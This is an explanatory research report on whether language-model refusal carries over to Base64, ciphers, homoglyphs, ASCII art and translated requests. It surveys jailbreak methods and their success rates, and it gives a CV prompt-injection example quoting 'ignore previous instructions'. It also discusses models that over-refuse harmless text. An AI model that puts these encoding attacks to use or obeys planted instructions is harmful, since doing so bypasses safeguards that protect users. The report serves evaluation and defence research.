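# Do the safety behaviors of language models carry over to encoded, enciphered and translated input?

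## What does it mean for safety behavior to carry over to another form of text?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time. Its developers first train it on a large collection of writing, which is called pretraining, and then train it further to act as an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions within limits. This report examines two of those limits as safety behaviors. The assistant should decline requests for help with serious harm, and it should not obey instructions that a stranger has planted in a web page or email it is processing.

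Developers teach models safety behaviors mostly in ordinary English. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) describes existing safety datasets as heavily English-centric in both language and culture. But people can write the same request in Yoruba, in Morse code, backwards, or in a computer format that looks like gibberish. A model that can understand such text may or may not apply the same limits to it. To state that question exactly, we need to know something about how a model receives text and how it learns to refuse.

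### From characters to tokens

A computer stores text as a sequence of code points, the numbers the Unicode standard assigns to characters. A format such as UTF-8 then turns the code points into bytes, as *Back to Bytes* (2025) describes. UTF-8 uses one byte for a plain English letter and up to four for other characters. It is the primary method of preparing text for language models, according to *When does text encoding matter for language modeling?* (2026).

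Most models process text as tokens, which are groups of bytes made by a program called a tokenizer. OpenAI's help page *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that an English token covers about four characters, or three quarters of a word. A change in capitalization or spacing can change the token, so "red", "Red" and "red" with a space in front of it can be three different tokens.

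Tokenizers are usually built with byte-pair encoding, which finds the pair of neighboring units that occurs most often in the training text, merges the pair into one new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. Common words end up as single tokens. The University of New Mexico's *LLM literacy series* explains that the vocabulary is fixed once training is over (100,277 tokens for GPT-4, about twice that for some later OpenAI models), so a rare string stays split into pieces as small as a single byte.

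The token sequence therefore depends on how the text is written, even when the content is the same. *Broken-Token* (Zychlinski and Kainan, 2025) gives the example of a 613-character passage from Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech. The passage makes 128 tokens in English, but 294 after a cipher moves every letter three places along the alphabet, which leaves its length unchanged.

### How models learn to refuse

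Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token and doesn't specifically reward refusal, so developers train models to refuse afterwards. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, an OpenAI paper by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), describes the traditional approach as teaching a boundary, where the model either complies fully or refuses outright depending on what the user seems to intend. The paper's own method, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, has two stages.

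In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good examples. To make an example, the researchers give a reasoning model a prompt together with the written safety policy for that topic and an instruction to consult it. They record the reasoning and the answer, use a judge model to filter out unsafe answers, and train on the original prompt with the policy removed. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and receives a reward for each:

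r = h × s

The factor s measures how well the answer follows the policy, and h measures how much it helps the user, both on a scale from 0 to 1. An answer with s = 0 scores zero overall, however helpful it is. A courteous refusal that points to a safe alternative can still have a high h. This scoring creates a middle option between answering and refusing. Under the policy, for example, the model may answer a question about how car thieves work with only a broad overview of well-known methods.

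Training also has to include harmless requests, or the model may learn to refuse anything that contains an alarming word. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) illustrates this fault, known as over-refusal, with the prompt "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a computer program. The report on Nvidia's model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to train on pairs of answers with the better one marked. The data favors a safe answer over an unsafe one when the prompt is harmful, and a helpful answer over a refusal when the prompt is safe.

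All these lessons come as prompts with specific wording. Developers have to test how far their effect spreads to prompts with quite different tokens, because the procedure doesn't determine this.

Many services add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs, its outputs, or both. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical family of guard models, which sorts prompts and responses into safe, controversial and unsafe and supports 119 languages and dialects. One version checks each token of a response as the main model writes it. The Qwen team also trained on pairs of prompts that look alike but differ in how harmful they are, so that the guard does not flag "How to make a cake" because of the word "make". *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes one classifier for inputs and another for outputs, where the input classifier can also catch attempts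 to get around the output classifier. A successor system, in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), judges each output in the context of its conversation. This helps when an output means little by itself, for instance because the user and the model agreed on a private code earlier.

A guard may be better or worse at decoding text than the model it protects. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) pointed out that a filter that cannot decode a text cannot flag its contents. Safety behavior can therefore fail to carry over in the guard, the main model, or both.

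### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

People get around these protections in two main ways, jailbreaking and prompt injection, and the names are easy to mix up. Willison (2024), a software developer who writes about language models, complained that people wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent. Wei and colleagues describe an attacker who wants an on-topic response to a prompt P that the model would refuse, and who submits a modified prompt P′ instead. Rewriting P in another form of text is one way to modify it. Role play and elaborate instructions are others, and they can work in plain English.

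In a prompt injection, a model follows instructions contained in the material it is processing as if its user or operator had given them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This is an indirect injection because the applicant never talks to the model directly. It can work because the system joins the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text into a single prompt, and the model, which only predicts the next token, has no built-in distinction between instructions and data.

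Jailbreaks and injections overlap. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists jailbreaking as one possible goal of an injection, along with leaking private data and misusing connected tools. A jailbreak is an attempt to get content that the model should not give to that user, whereas the text of an injection may be harmless in itself. For example, "Open the blue door" is a legitimate command when a homeowner types it to a home assistant, but it is an attack when it appears in a delivery company's email that the homeowner has asked the assistant to summarize. A test of refusal therefore depends on what a text asks for, while a test of resistance to injection depends on whose text it is. Putting the text in another form can obscure both the request and its source.

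### One sentence in several forms

The same command can show what changing the form of a text involves.

| Input form | "Open the blue door" becomes |
|---|---|
| Encoding: Base64 | T3BlbiB0aGUgYmx1ZSBkb29y |
| Cipher: ROT13 | Bcra gur oyhr qbbe |
| Altered characters: leetspeak | 0p3n th3 blu3 d00r |
| Altered characters: homoglyphs | Open the blue dооr (with two Cyrillic letters) |
| Translation: Hindi | नीला दरवाज़ा खोलो |
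| Transliteration: Hindi in Latin letters | neela darwaza kholo |
| Mixed languages: Hindi and English | blue darwaza kholo |

An encoding is a public rule for rewriting text that needs no key, so anyone can reverse it. Morse code, Base64 and writing a text backwards are all examples. (UTF-8 is an encoding in a wider sense, but plain text goes through it too.) Base64 takes three bytes at a time and writes them as four characters. The letters "Ope" have the byte values 79, 112 and 101, which make 24 binary digits. Split into four groups of six, those digits give the numbers 19, 55, 1 and 37, which a fixed table of 64 characters turns into "T3Bl". The 18 characters of the sentence become 24. Base64 ignores word boundaries, so the encoding of a word depends on where it starts in the three-byte cycle. The word "the" alone becomes "dGhl", but that string doesn't appear in the encoded sentence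 because "the" starts at a different point in the cycle there.

A cipher replaces or reorders letters according to a key, which the prompt may include. In the Caesar cipher, the key is the number of places each letter moves along the alphabet. With a key of 3, "Open the blue door" becomes "Rshq wkh eoxh grru". ROT13 is a Caesar cipher with a key of 13, half the alphabet, so applying it twice restores the original. Unlike Base64, the Caesar cipher preserves word lengths and spaces.

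Text with altered characters stays mostly legible to a person. Leetspeak replaces letters with digits of a similar shape. A homoglyph is a character that looks like another but has a different code. Most fonts draw the Cyrillic "о" in the table and the Latin "o" alike, but in UTF-8 the Cyrillic letter takes two bytes and the Latin letter takes one. Some characters are invisible, such as the zero-width space. Inserting one between every two letters greatly changes the token sequence, though the text looks the same on the screen.

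Translation replaces every word and keeps the message. The new language may be one with plenty of text in the training data, such as French, or a low-resource language with little, such as Yoruba or Khmer. Transliteration keeps the language and changes the script. Many people also mix two languages within a sentence. Unlike encoded or enciphered text, these are all forms that millions of people write in every day with no thought of hiding anything.

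In plain English, the sentence would probably be four tokens, one for each word. In the other forms, the number of tokens changes and so do the tokens themselves, in most cases completely. A reader can still recover the meaning with a decoding table, a key or a knowledge of Hindi, depending on the form.

### What carrying over requires

Let x be a request in plain text and T a change of form that keeps its meaning, so that T(x) is the same request in the new form. A model's safety behavior carries over to T if two conditions hold:

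- when the model should refuse x, it refuses T(x);
- when the model should answer x, it answers T(x).

Similarly, if the model should ignore a planted instruction in plain text, it should ignore the same instruction in the form T.

The word "should" refers to the right response to x, not the model's actual response. A safety policy has to define the right response. A model that gives harmful help in both English and Base64 is consistent, but it had no safety behavior to carry over. If the policy calls for a limited answer, as with the car thieves, the limits should be the same in both forms.

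The change T must also preserve the meaning. Encodings and most ciphers can be reversed exactly, so there is little doubt that they do. Translations are approximate, and Neuwinger and colleagues warn that a test with unnatural prompts measures the quality of the translation rather than safety. They also make versions that substitute a local organization or event. Such a version may be a better test of how people in a country would ask, but it is a new request rather than T(x).

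The task surrounding the hidden text is also part of x. Asking a model to decipher a message is different from asking it to do what the message says. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?*, count it as over-refusal when a model declines to decipher a harmful instruction, since deciphering does not carry the instruction out. They do not count a refusal as over-refusal when the hidden text is itself a harmful answer, because deciphering it produces the harmful material.

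A model can fail the definition in three ways:

- **Harmful compliance.** The model gives help with T(x) that it should have refused for x.
- **Over-refusal.** The model refuses T(x) although x is harmless, for example by declining to respond to "Bcra gur oyhr qbbe" on safety grounds.
- **Comprehension failure.** The response shows that the model did not recover what the input said. It may admit this, or it may confidently answer some other question.

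Comprehension failure is awkward to score. If a model fails to understand a harmful request, no harm results, and a careless count would treat the failure as safe behavior. Wei and colleagues used a separate label, "unclear", for responses that were neither a refusal nor on topic.

The second condition is open to dispute. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, acknowledge the argument that a model may be right to refuse all text written in homoglyphs, since few legitimate users send any, but take no position on it. The argument has some force for homoglyphs but none for Khmer, because blanket refusal would shut out everyone who writes in the language. Even where blanket refusal is acceptable, it is a response to the look of a text and does not show whether the model can tell a harmful request from a harmless one in that form. The harm gap, which is the refusal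 rate on harmful requests minus the rate on matched harmless ones, measures that ability.

Wei and colleagues hypothesized that safety behavior can fail to carry over because pretraining covers a larger and more varied range of text than safety training does, so a model's abilities can extend to forms of input that its safety training does not reach. They called this mismatched generalization. In 2025, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still called it a prominent hypothesis and described the specific reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood.

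The hypothesis predicts harmful compliance only in forms that the model can read. If a model cannot read ROT13, it will give a confused reply to a harmful request in ROT13, whatever its safety training covered. If it can read ROT13 but was not trained to refuse harmful requests written that way, it may answer. Wei and colleagues expected the set of readable forms to grow with each generation of models, and used ROT13 as their example of a form that GPT-4 could not reliably follow but a successor might. If a model's only protection in some form is that it cannot read that form, it will lose the protection as it improves.

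## How is refusal of encoded requests measured, and when does a high score mislead?

### The usual test

Most tests of encoded requests follow the same steps. Researchers take a published set of harmful requests and rewrite each one with an encoding, a cipher or altered characters. They put the result into a template, a short fixed text with instructions for handling the encoded request. A judge, which may be a list of refusal phrases or another language model, then labels each of the model's responses. The outcome is usually one number, either the refusal rate or the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

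The attack success rate depends partly on the number of attempts per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that a common version of the metric counts a request as a success if any of several attempts gets through. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. For the same model, a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60% after 90 attempts.

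A high refusal rate can also mislead if every request in the test is harmful. A model that refuses all encoded requests, or whose confused replies the judge counts as refusals, can score as high as one that understands the requests and refuses them because they are harmful.

Zhang and colleagues read eleven papers on attacks that transform the input, along with two benchmarks of over-refusal, to see how many had sent harmless requests transformed in the same way as the attacks and counted the refusals. Only *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (Handa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) had done so. It reworded 50 harmful requests to make them safe while keeping the alarming words, then put them through five ciphers. Wei and colleagues (2023) came close, but tested only one harmless prompt, which one model refused under some attacks. The over-refusal benchmarks used only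 plain text.

### Adding harmless requests

Zhang and colleagues then ran the fuller test on four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They took their prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection that pairs 100 harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. Because the themes match, a model that treats the two sets differently must be responding to the harm and not just the topic. Each model received all 200 requests in plain text, and again in the attack template with 21 Latin characters replaced by Cyrillic lookalikes (homoglyphs). OpenAI's GPT-5 mini judged which responses were refusals.

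| Model | Harmful refused: plain text | Harmful refused: homoglyphs | Harmless refused: plain text | Harmless refused: homoglyphs | Harm gap: plain text | Harm gap: homoglyphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.99 | +0.82 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.30 | +0.81 | +0.61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.16 | 0.48 | +0.79 | +0.45 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.38 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.63 | +0.37 | +0.28 |

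In plain text, Llama refused 92 of the harmful requests and 10 of the harmless ones, so its harm gap was 0.92 − 0.10 = +0.82. With homoglyphs, it refused 99 of each, and the gap fell to 0.99 − 0.99 = 0.00. Qwen kept most of its gap with homoglyphs, at 0.91 − 0.30 = +0.61. Someone who saw only the refusal rates on harmful requests would compare 0.99 with 0.91 and rank Llama as the safer model, although its refusals no longer depended on whether a request was harmful.

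With homoglyphs, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 0.38 to 0.91 for harmful requests and from 0.01 to 0.63 for harmless ones. This made it much safer on the usual measure, which counts only refusals of harmful requests, but its harm gap fell slightly, by an amount that could be chance.

Among the four models, the gap between the highest and lowest refusal rates for harmful requests was 0.57 in plain text but only 0.08 with homoglyphs. Four identical models would typically differ by about 0.04 by chance. For harmless requests, the gap grew from 0.15 in plain text to 0.69 with homoglyphs. Nearly all the information that distinguishes these models under homoglyphs therefore comes from the harmless requests, which researchers usually leave out of the test.

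Poor reading doesn't explain the refusals of harmless text. When Zhang and colleagues asked the models to decode and restate the homoglyph requests, the models succeeded on 88% to 98% of the harmful ones. They did about equally well on the harmless ones, except for Tülu, which succeeded on 78% of the harmless requests and 88% of the harmful ones.

A second alteration replaces ordinary letters with Unicode's mathematical bold letters. In this form, Llama had a harm gap of +0.18, compared with zero for homoglyphs, and Qwen had one of +0.77. Mistral could not read the bold letters and was scored as refusing all 200 requests, so a harm gap would be meaningless for it. Llama's complete loss of the harm gap is therefore a result for one model with one kind of altered character. The researchers also tried five other forms, including Base64, but left them out of the comparison because the models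 could not read them or too often just repeated the input.

### Separating the template from the characters

An attack prompt differs from a plain request in both its altered characters and the template that introduces them. Zhang and colleagues separated the two by putting the same template around unaltered text.

In this run, the template caused most of the drop in Llama's harm gap, which fell from +0.83 in plain text to +0.16 when the template surrounded legible text and −0.01 when the characters changed as well. Llama's refusal rate on harmless requests rose from 10% to 83% to 99% across the same three conditions. Qwen's harm gap went from +0.82 to +0.80 to +0.55, so the characters caused almost all of its loss. Tülu was more like Llama.

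For Llama, the test mostly measured the effect of telling the model that a request was encoded. Without the control, a researcher testing mismatched generalization, which concerns the form of the text, could easily have attributed Llama's behavior to the homoglyphs.

### Following one model through its training

Comparing four finished models can't isolate the effect of training because they differ in too many other ways. Tülu 3 allows a better comparison because its developers published the model after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization (which uses pairs of answers with the better one marked) and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Zhang and colleagues tested the version from each stage on the same 200 requests.

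| After this stage | Harm gap in plain text | Harm gap with homoglyphs | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1.00 − 0.45 = +0.55 | 0.99 − 0.79 = +0.20 | 0.35 |
| Preference optimization | 0.96 − 0.17 = +0.79 | 0.90 − 0.61 = +0.29 | 0.50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.96 − 0.16 = +0.80 | 0.94 − 0.48 = +0.46 | 0.34 |

The harm gaps for plain text and homoglyph text both rose by about a quarter, mainly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. Tülu's developers had added harmless examples to the training data to reduce these refusals. The 95% confidence interval for the homoglyph increase was +0.14 to +0.38. Plain text improved by as much, so the difference between the two gaps did not change.

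The usual measure, the refusal rate on harmful requests, would not have shown any of this. For homoglyph requests, it fell from 0.99 to 0.94 after training, a change of five requests, too few to rule out chance. If anything, the drop would suggest that training had made the model slightly worse.

These results are tentative. With 100 requests per condition, Zhang and colleagues treat differences below roughly 0.15 as unresolved. They chose their thresholds and input forms using the same 200 requests on which they report results. The pipeline result comes from one developer's recipe, and the models are far smaller than the leading commercial ones. However, the main point about measurement holds if even one model behaves like Llama, and the drop for Llama is much too large to be sampling error.

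### Counting the requests that a model misreads

Zhang and colleagues mostly avoided forms that their models could not read. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (Maddula, 2026) included such forms and counted how often the models misread them.

Maddula started with 300 harmful requests and produced six altered versions of each, using emojis, homoglyphs, leetspeak, Base64, invisible characters and a mixture. Five open models of 3 to 9 billion parameters answered all 2,100 prompts, which gave 10,500 responses. A large Nvidia model sorted most of them into four outcomes:

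- harmful compliance, where the model understood the request and gave usable help;
- a safe response, such as a refusal or a safe redirection;
- comprehension failure;
- indeterminate, for empty or garbled output.

In plain text, harmful compliance was 22.87% and comprehension failure was 0.27%. In Base64, harmful compliance fell to 0.13% but comprehension failure rose to 65.60%, so the compliance figure alone would misleadingly suggest a large improvement in safety. Leetspeak had a similar but smaller effect, with 2.40% harmful compliance and 36.47% comprehension failure.

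Because every altered prompt came from a known original, Maddula could track how responses to the same request changed. In plain text, the models had complied with harmful requests 343 times. When the same models received the same requests in Base64, none of those cases stayed harmful, but only 34, about one in ten, became safe responses. Another 299 became comprehension failures, and 10 were indeterminate.

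Some models misread the encoded request and answered confidently anyway. Mistral 7B responded to a Base64 request about attacking a database with a claim to have decoded it, followed by a recipe for tomato sauce. Gemma 3 4B responded to another harmful request with plans for a pineapple-themed birthday party.

The results differ widely between models, and most of the apparent improvement in the average comes from Mistral, a weakly protected model that could rarely read Base64. Mistral complied with 91% of the plain requests, which accounts for 273 of the 343 cases, and it misread nearly 97% of the Base64 requests. Gemma 2 9B misread only 16% of the Base64 requests and gave a safe response to 83%.

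Even the safe responses are hard to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B had a comprehension failure on 27% of the Base64 prompts, and nearly all the rest counted as safe. Yet Zhang and colleagues found that none of their four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, could read Base64, and Handa and colleagues found that Llama decoded none of 50 Base64 requests. The set-ups differ, but many of Llama's safe responses were probably refusals of text it had not decoded. Maddula acknowledges that a short refusal does not show whether the model understood the prompt.

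The study included no harmless requests, so it cannot measure a harm gap or how often the models would misread ordinary text in the same forms. The altered prompts also contained emojis or extra wording that the plain ones lacked. Maddula ran compressed versions of the models, which may have made the prompts harder for them to read, and asked three of the five to keep answers under 75 words. Larger models misread far less, and Handa and colleagues found that GPT-4o already decoded every Base64 request in their set, so the 65.60% should not be taken as an estimate for current commercial systems.

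A sixth model, GPT-OSS 20B, shows how a fault in the test can make a model look safe. It returned an empty answer to all 300 Base64 prompts. Maddula suspected the generation settings, re-ran 46 prompts from the affected part of the experiment without a length limit, and got an answer to every one. Counting only harmful answers would have given the model a perfect score on Base64.

### Errors by judges

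The tomato sauce recipe can make a model look dangerous, safe or confused, depending on the judge. A judge that looks for refusal phrases would find none and record a successful attack. Under the rules of *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusal, any response without content that helps with the harmful request counts as a refusal, so the recipe would raise the refusal rate. Maddula's scheme would classify it as a comprehension failure.

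Researchers noticed the first of these errors early. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for requests that had merely been translated into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. They proposed a score that requires useful content:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

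Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two terms are ratings from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing.

The method used to judge answers can decide the result. Nguyen and colleagues attacked three open models with requests in low-resource languages, translated the answers back into English and judged them in several ways. The attack success rate was 96.0% when they searched for refusal phrases and 2.7% when a model judged the answers using the StrongREJECT instructions. They examined 50 of the answers from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

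Language models make mistakes as judges too. Zhang and colleagues tried a judge meant to detect successful jailbreaks, and it wrongly flagged 61% to 70% of the responses to harmless plain-text requests. On harmful requests, the share it flagged was almost exactly one minus the refusal rate. It was flagging any answer, harmful or not, and the researchers decided not to publish any attack success rates.

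The study's refusal judge had the opposite weakness, because it counted more than declining to help as a refusal. The researchers had instructed it to include responses that merely repeated the request or were irrelevant. When they gave it 1,500 bare strings of transformed text, which contain no refusal, it labelled every one a refusal. They recalculated the harm gaps without such echoes, and the homoglyph figures barely changed. But when two other models checked a sample of the judge's refusals, one classed 63% as echoes or irrelevant answers and the other 49%.

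*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) compared eight judge models on the same responses. One set contained 900 responses by Gemma 3 12B to many kinds of jailbreak prompts. Claude Opus 5 found 179 harmful answers among them, and Llama-3.1-8B found none. Llama still agreed with the study's reference judge on 78.0% of the responses, but a judge that always answered "refusal" would have agreed on 71.6%.

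The reference judge classed 99 of Qwen2.5-7B's responses to 100 encoded requests as non-refusals, but none as harmful. The same result could therefore be reported as a 99% failure to refuse or a 100% failure of the attack. The eight judges' counts of non-refusals ranged from 49 to 100. Bin Safi attributes this disagreement to the lack of a label for coherent answers to misread requests.

Small judges in that study missed harmful answers, but judges can also flag harmless ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares safety judges with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four judges did little better on average than chance. One attack in the study tries many random character changes to a request and keeps the response that a judge rates most harmful. In one example, it had the highest success rate of the attacks compared, but the lowest after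 correcting for false alarms. Another judge had already flagged all the labelled responses as harmful, so they were probably harder to judge than average, and the study doesn't measure how many harmful answers that first judge missed. The results suggest that a vote among judges is a poor remedy, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong.

Maddula's labels also contain errors. A human annotator agreed with the labels on 93 of 100 randomly drawn responses, but on only 15 of 25 responses labeled safe or as comprehension failures in the forms that were hardest to read. Of 29 labeled comprehension failures checked in those forms, the annotator confirmed 19, judged six safe and judged two harmful. The reported rate of comprehension failure may therefore be too high, and the tiny rate of harmful compliance may be too low.

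### Controls for a sound test

These problems have fairly cheap remedies, most of which need only a few hundred more prompts:

- Send every request in plain text as well. Zhang and colleagues at first lacked this baseline for the Tülu stages. They saw refusals of harmless altered text fall and concluded that training was repairing the harm gap, then withdrew the claim when refusals of plain text turned out to have fallen too.
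- Send matched harmless requests in every form, and report both refusal rates along with the harm gap.
- Put the attack template around unaltered text, to separate its effect from that of the new form.
- Measure comprehension separately, for harmful and harmless requests alike. One way is to ask the model to restate the text. Souly and colleagues also put harmless exam questions through each jailbreak, and found that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusal tended to lower GPT-4o's scores.
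- Give comprehension failures and empty outputs their own labels, and publish the count for every label. A judge that never uses the label for harmful answers is then easy to spot.
- Check the judge against people on responses to the forms in the test. Running it on answers to harmless plain requests is a quick additional check, since it should find no successful attacks.
- Keep the number of attempts and the generation settings the same across comparisons. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates set unlike quantities side by side.
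- Repeat the run. Zhang and colleagues used settings that should give the same answer every time, yet only 12% to 58% of responses came back identical, and the harm gap moved by 0.01 to 0.06.

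## Do models still refuse when a request is encoded or enciphered?

Few studies of encoded requests have used all of these controls, but several used one or two, and the control results are often more informative than the headline success rates. The studies span 2023 to 2026, when models became able to read many more forms of text.

### Base64 in 2023 and 2024

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. They labeled every response by hand. When the requests were in plain text, GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to one and Claude to none. Under the Base64 attack, GPT-4 gave 11 harmful answers (34%) and Claude 12 (38%).

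Encoding the request explains only part of this increase, because the attack also asked for an answer in Base64. With only the request in Base64, GPT-4 gave three harmful answers and Claude gave none. With only the answer in Base64, GPT-4 gave two and Claude gave one. Wei and colleagues inferred that how a model begins its answer influences whether it refuses. On this view, a model that has begun its answer in Base64 is less likely to refuse.

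Each model also received a harmless question, whose answer was "unicorn", to check that it could still respond correctly under each attack. GPT-4 answered correctly in every version of the Base64 test. GPT-3.5 Turbo failed in every version. In the main version, it gave harmful answers to only 3% of the harmful requests, and 91% of its responses to them were unclear. Its failure on the harmless question shows that the low rate of harmful answers was mostly due to poor comprehension, not safety training. Claude answered the harmless question correctly when only the input was in Base64, but not when the output had to be as well. A single question can't measure how often a model refuses harmless text.

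By late 2024, Base64 was much less effective against OpenAI's leading model. Handa and colleagues tested 50 harmful requests on four models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. GPT-4o decoded every Base64 request but gave a harmful answer to only 10% of them.

In 2023, 62% of GPT-4's responses to ROT13 requests were unclear and 16% were harmful. Wei and colleagues expected a later model to read ROT13 reliably, and GPT-4o decoded 98% of the requests. Its answers were harmful 24% of the time, so it responded safely to most of the requests it could read. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different requests, prompts and judges. Handa and colleagues believe that developers had added common encodings to their safety training. That would explain the results, but they inferred it from falling attack success rates, not from the training data.

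### The prompt around the cipher

Soon after the first Base64 tests, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 with a range of encodings and ciphers, in English and Chinese. Their method, CipherChat, puts the request inside a prompt that sets up a conversation in cipher and includes harmful examples. They drew 199 requests from each of 11 subject areas and had GPT-4 judge whether the responses were unsafe. People who checked GPT-4's judgments on the crime requests found them right 96.3% of the time on average.

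GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 73.4% of English requests about crime when they were written in the Caesar cipher and 55.3% when they were in Morse code, compared with none in plain text. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not use either form. None of the 50 responses sampled for each form was both natural and relevant.

In one condition, Yuan and colleagues kept the talk of communicating in cipher but wrote the request and the harmful examples in ordinary English. GPT-4 gave unsafe responses to 70.9% of the requests, about as many as with the Caesar cipher. When they kept the examples but removed the talk of a cipher, the rate fell to 1.0%. They suggest that the prompt brings out a "secret cipher" of the model's own. A simpler explanation is that the framing and the examples together weakened refusal, whether or not the text was enciphered. In that case, the prompt caused much of the apparent failure of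 refusal to carry over to ciphers.

The effect of such framing depends on the model. In the homoglyph study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues, a template that labeled the text as encoded made Llama-3.1-8B refuse nearly everything, whereas the CipherChat prompt made GPT-4 refuse less.

Handa and colleagues provide a similar control. Their main results range from 40% for GPT-4o to 88% for Llama-3.1-8B and come from a cipher they invented for the study, which works on whole words. Their prompts also contained a sentence meant to nudge the model toward an unsafe response, and they tested this sentence with the plain request as well.

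| Model | Harmful answers: nudge, plain text | Harmful answers: nudge and invented cipher | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 40% | +40 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 8% | 66% | +58 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 48% | 54% | +6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66% | 88% | +22 |

The cipher made a large difference to GPT-4o and Gemini, which mostly resisted the nudge in plain text. For the larger Llama, the difference was three requests out of 50. The smaller Llama had the highest attack success rate in the study, but it gave harmful answers to two thirds of the requests without a cipher.

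The smaller Llama could not decode Base64, and encoding requests this way cut its rate of harmful answers from 66% to 16%. Anyone with a copy of an open model can also attack it more directly. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) needed strong attacks on Llama and Qwen models, and for their main tests they wrote the start of the model's answer or disabled refusal inside the model. Encoded requests are therefore more of a concern for models that people can reach only through a developer's service.

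### Requests that a model can read only in part

A model can answer a request without decoding all of it. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) wrote the words most likely to cause a refusal in ASCII art, as letters drawn with keyboard characters, and left the rest of the request in plain English. They sent 50 requests to each of five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a small Llama 2. GPT-4 rated the harm in each response from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack.

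When the researchers could use any font for the pictures, the average success rate was 52%, compared with 1% for direct requests. Rates ranged from 20% for Llama 2 to 78% for GPT-3.5. With a single font, the average was 36%.

The models could hardly read the pictures. In a separate test on harmless letters and digits, the best model, GPT-4, recognized 25% of single characters and 3% of strings of two to four characters. But the pictures hid only the words that usually set off a refusal, and the rest of the request was still readable. Jiang and colleagues suggest that models worked out the hidden word from the words around it, as a person can guess the missing word in "Please water the ___ on the windowsill".

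Jiang and colleagues also trained GPT-3.5 to read the pictures, which raised its reading accuracy from 10% to 72%. The number of its responses with the highest harm rating then fell from 36 of 50 (72%) to 32 of 50 (64%). A difference of four responses is too small to show that better reading helped the model refuse, but there is no sign that it made the model more dangerous.

Models also guess when they decode ciphers. Handa and colleagues gave GPT-4o harmless sentences in ten forms, including Base64, ROT13 and several uncommon or invented ciphers. It decoded 71% of the short English sentences, but only 18% after the researchers replaced the letters with random characters. Applying each cipher's rule should have worked about as well on the random strings, so GPT-4o evidently relied on what an English sentence is likely to contain.

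### Ciphers that the prompt teaches

Yuan and colleagues found in 2023 that models couldn't use ciphers absent from their training data, so those ciphers did not work as attacks. By 2024, this limit was no longer reliable. *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (2024; ICLR 2025) tested randomly generated codes that a model learns from examples in the prompt, using five models and 320 harmful requests. A language model screened the responses, and people then removed its false alarms, accepting only answers that were practical, specific and factually correct.

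| Model | Requests with at least one harmful answer | Tries per request |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 82.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 78.1% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.3% | 20 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 40 |

Repeated tries more than doubled the success rate of a single attempt on every model. For comparison, the researchers also tested 11 older encodings. At least one of them worked for 15% to 40% of the requests, depending on the model, though this test used fewer tries.

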